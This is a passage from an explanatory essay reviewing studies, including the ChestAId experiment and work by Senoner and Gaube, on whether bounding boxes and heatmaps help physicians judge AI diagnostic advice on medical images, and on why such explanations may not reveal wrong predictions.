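The kind of explanation can change how quickly doctors accept advice. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere ran the ChestAId experiment in 2022 and published it in *Radiology* in 2024. The participants, 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians, each read eight chest radiographs. They first looked at each image without advice, then received advice presented as coming from an AI assistant called "ChestAId". Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two.

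One group of physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The results by group were:

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Example image | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 seconds |
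| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Example image | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant, but the experiment included so few cases with wrong advice that it could have missed a real difference. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

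Neither explanation did much to protect physicians from wrong advice. When ChestAId correctly reported a right-sided pneumothorax, 67 of the 69 physicians who saw a box gave the correct diagnosis. When it called the same pneumothorax a pneumonia, only 7 of 26 did. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were, so asking them whether they liked an explanation would not have revealed how it affected their diagnoses.

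If the percentages in the table held in practice, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses than example images as long as more than a quarter of the advice was right. At exactly a quarter, the 7.5-point gain on right advice balances the 2.5-point loss on wrong advice, which is three times as common. We can't tell from these results whether boxes are better than no explanation, because every physician saw either boxes or example images. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and Grad-CAM rarely marks a finding so precisely.

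### Studies in which heatmaps helped

The most direct evidence that heatmaps help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). Radiologists judged whether lung lesions were visible on chest radiographs. All of them received the same AI score for each radiograph, and a randomly chosen group also received a heatmap, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap or from chance.

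*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate in Senoner's experiments. Across the experiments, which also included factory inspectors, experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

This result is compatible with the three-hospital study because Chapagai and colleagues asked whether the position of the bright area predicts an error, whereas Senoner and colleagues let radiologists look at the area themselves. If the heatmap is bright on a small patch of lung, a radiologist can examine that patch on the radiograph and see whether it shows a nodule or a crossing of two blood vessels. This could work even if the maps of correct and wrong predictions were equally plausible, and it should work best for findings that a reader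 can recognise once pointed to the right place.

The benefit may also depend on the reader. *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, by Morton, describes a study led by Susanne Gaube in which annotations on chest radiographs made internal and emergency medicine physicians significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident, but their slight improvement in accuracy was not significant. The study tested correct advice, so it can't show whether annotations help anyone reject a wrong prediction.

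Less experienced readers may also be easier to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, on some of which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. For those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both cases. The marks were not heatmaps, and each group had only three readers, but the results suggest that the readers whom correct marks help most may also be the most likely to be misled by wrong ones.

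Other positive results are harder to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to about one), and their reading time fell by about a quarter. They always saw the heatmaps on the second reading, so familiarity with the images could explain part of both improvements. The maps were also unusually accurate, with a hit rate of 0.91. Wollek and colleagues found no such benefit from Grad-CAM maps of pneumothorax on radiographs.

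*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of ultrasound images, reports that heatmaps focused on the inside of the tumour when predictions were correct and missed the key features when they were wrong. The researchers told radiologists to be wary if a map was bright beyond the tumour's edge or mostly blue. Brightness beyond the edge is easier to check than any measure of enrichment, because a reader can see the tumour and compare the map with it. A mostly blue map is a less reliable warning, because its evidence may be concentrated in a small area.

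Two broader studies found mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to rate several kinds of explanation. A box combined with a written report scored best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the kinds of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so even an explanation that doctors rate highly may not help them notice a wrong diagnosis.

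### Reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general but cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise the reason in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), writing that users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unjustified intuition.

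Although Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI, they accept this argument for images. A pixel has no meaning by itself. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. They consider the argument weaker for health records, where the explanation can be a patient's glucose level and a doctor can judge whether that is a sensible reason for the prediction.

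Hatherley and colleagues discuss a different criticism, that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model's reasoning. This applies less to a network with a pooling head, since a CAM gives each cell's exact contribution to the score. But they also attribute to Ghassemi and colleagues the point that an explanation is not a justification, which holds even when the explanation is exact. In the skin fold example, an accurate account of why the network flagged a pneumothorax gives the doctor no reason to believe that the patient has one.

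In reply, Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on those experts anyway. They suggest combining explanations with other information, such as the system's known weaknesses and its past reliability. This seems reasonable, though most of the benefit may come from the record of reliability. A doctor who knows that about half of a network's flags are wrong has good reason to check each one, whatever its heatmap looks like.

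Cinà and colleagues also argue that doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and that an explanation can be one more piece of information. Senoner's experiment supports this for lung lesions, but Jabbour and colleagues' study shows that clinicians can give a bad prediction too much weight even when its explanation looks odd.

Second, explanations can expose gross faults. Developers can discard a clinically implausible model before an expensive trial, and doctors who notice strange explanations can report them. The heatmaps of the COVID-19 detectors show that this can be useful during development.

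Checking whether each heatmap is concentrated on the chest would catch few wrong flags. In the three-hospital study, fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, meaning that the map was less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. In Hanoi, where 656 of the 1,160 flags were wrong, that is at most 34 flags. Rejecting them would therefore have caught at most about 5% of the errors, even if all the rejected flags were wrong.

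In a later talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they saw how the model weighed its inputs than when they saw no explanation. She argues that doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population it is used on. Chapagai and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to use labelled local cases to adjust the decision thresholds and confidence scores rather than to calibrate a heatmap-based check.
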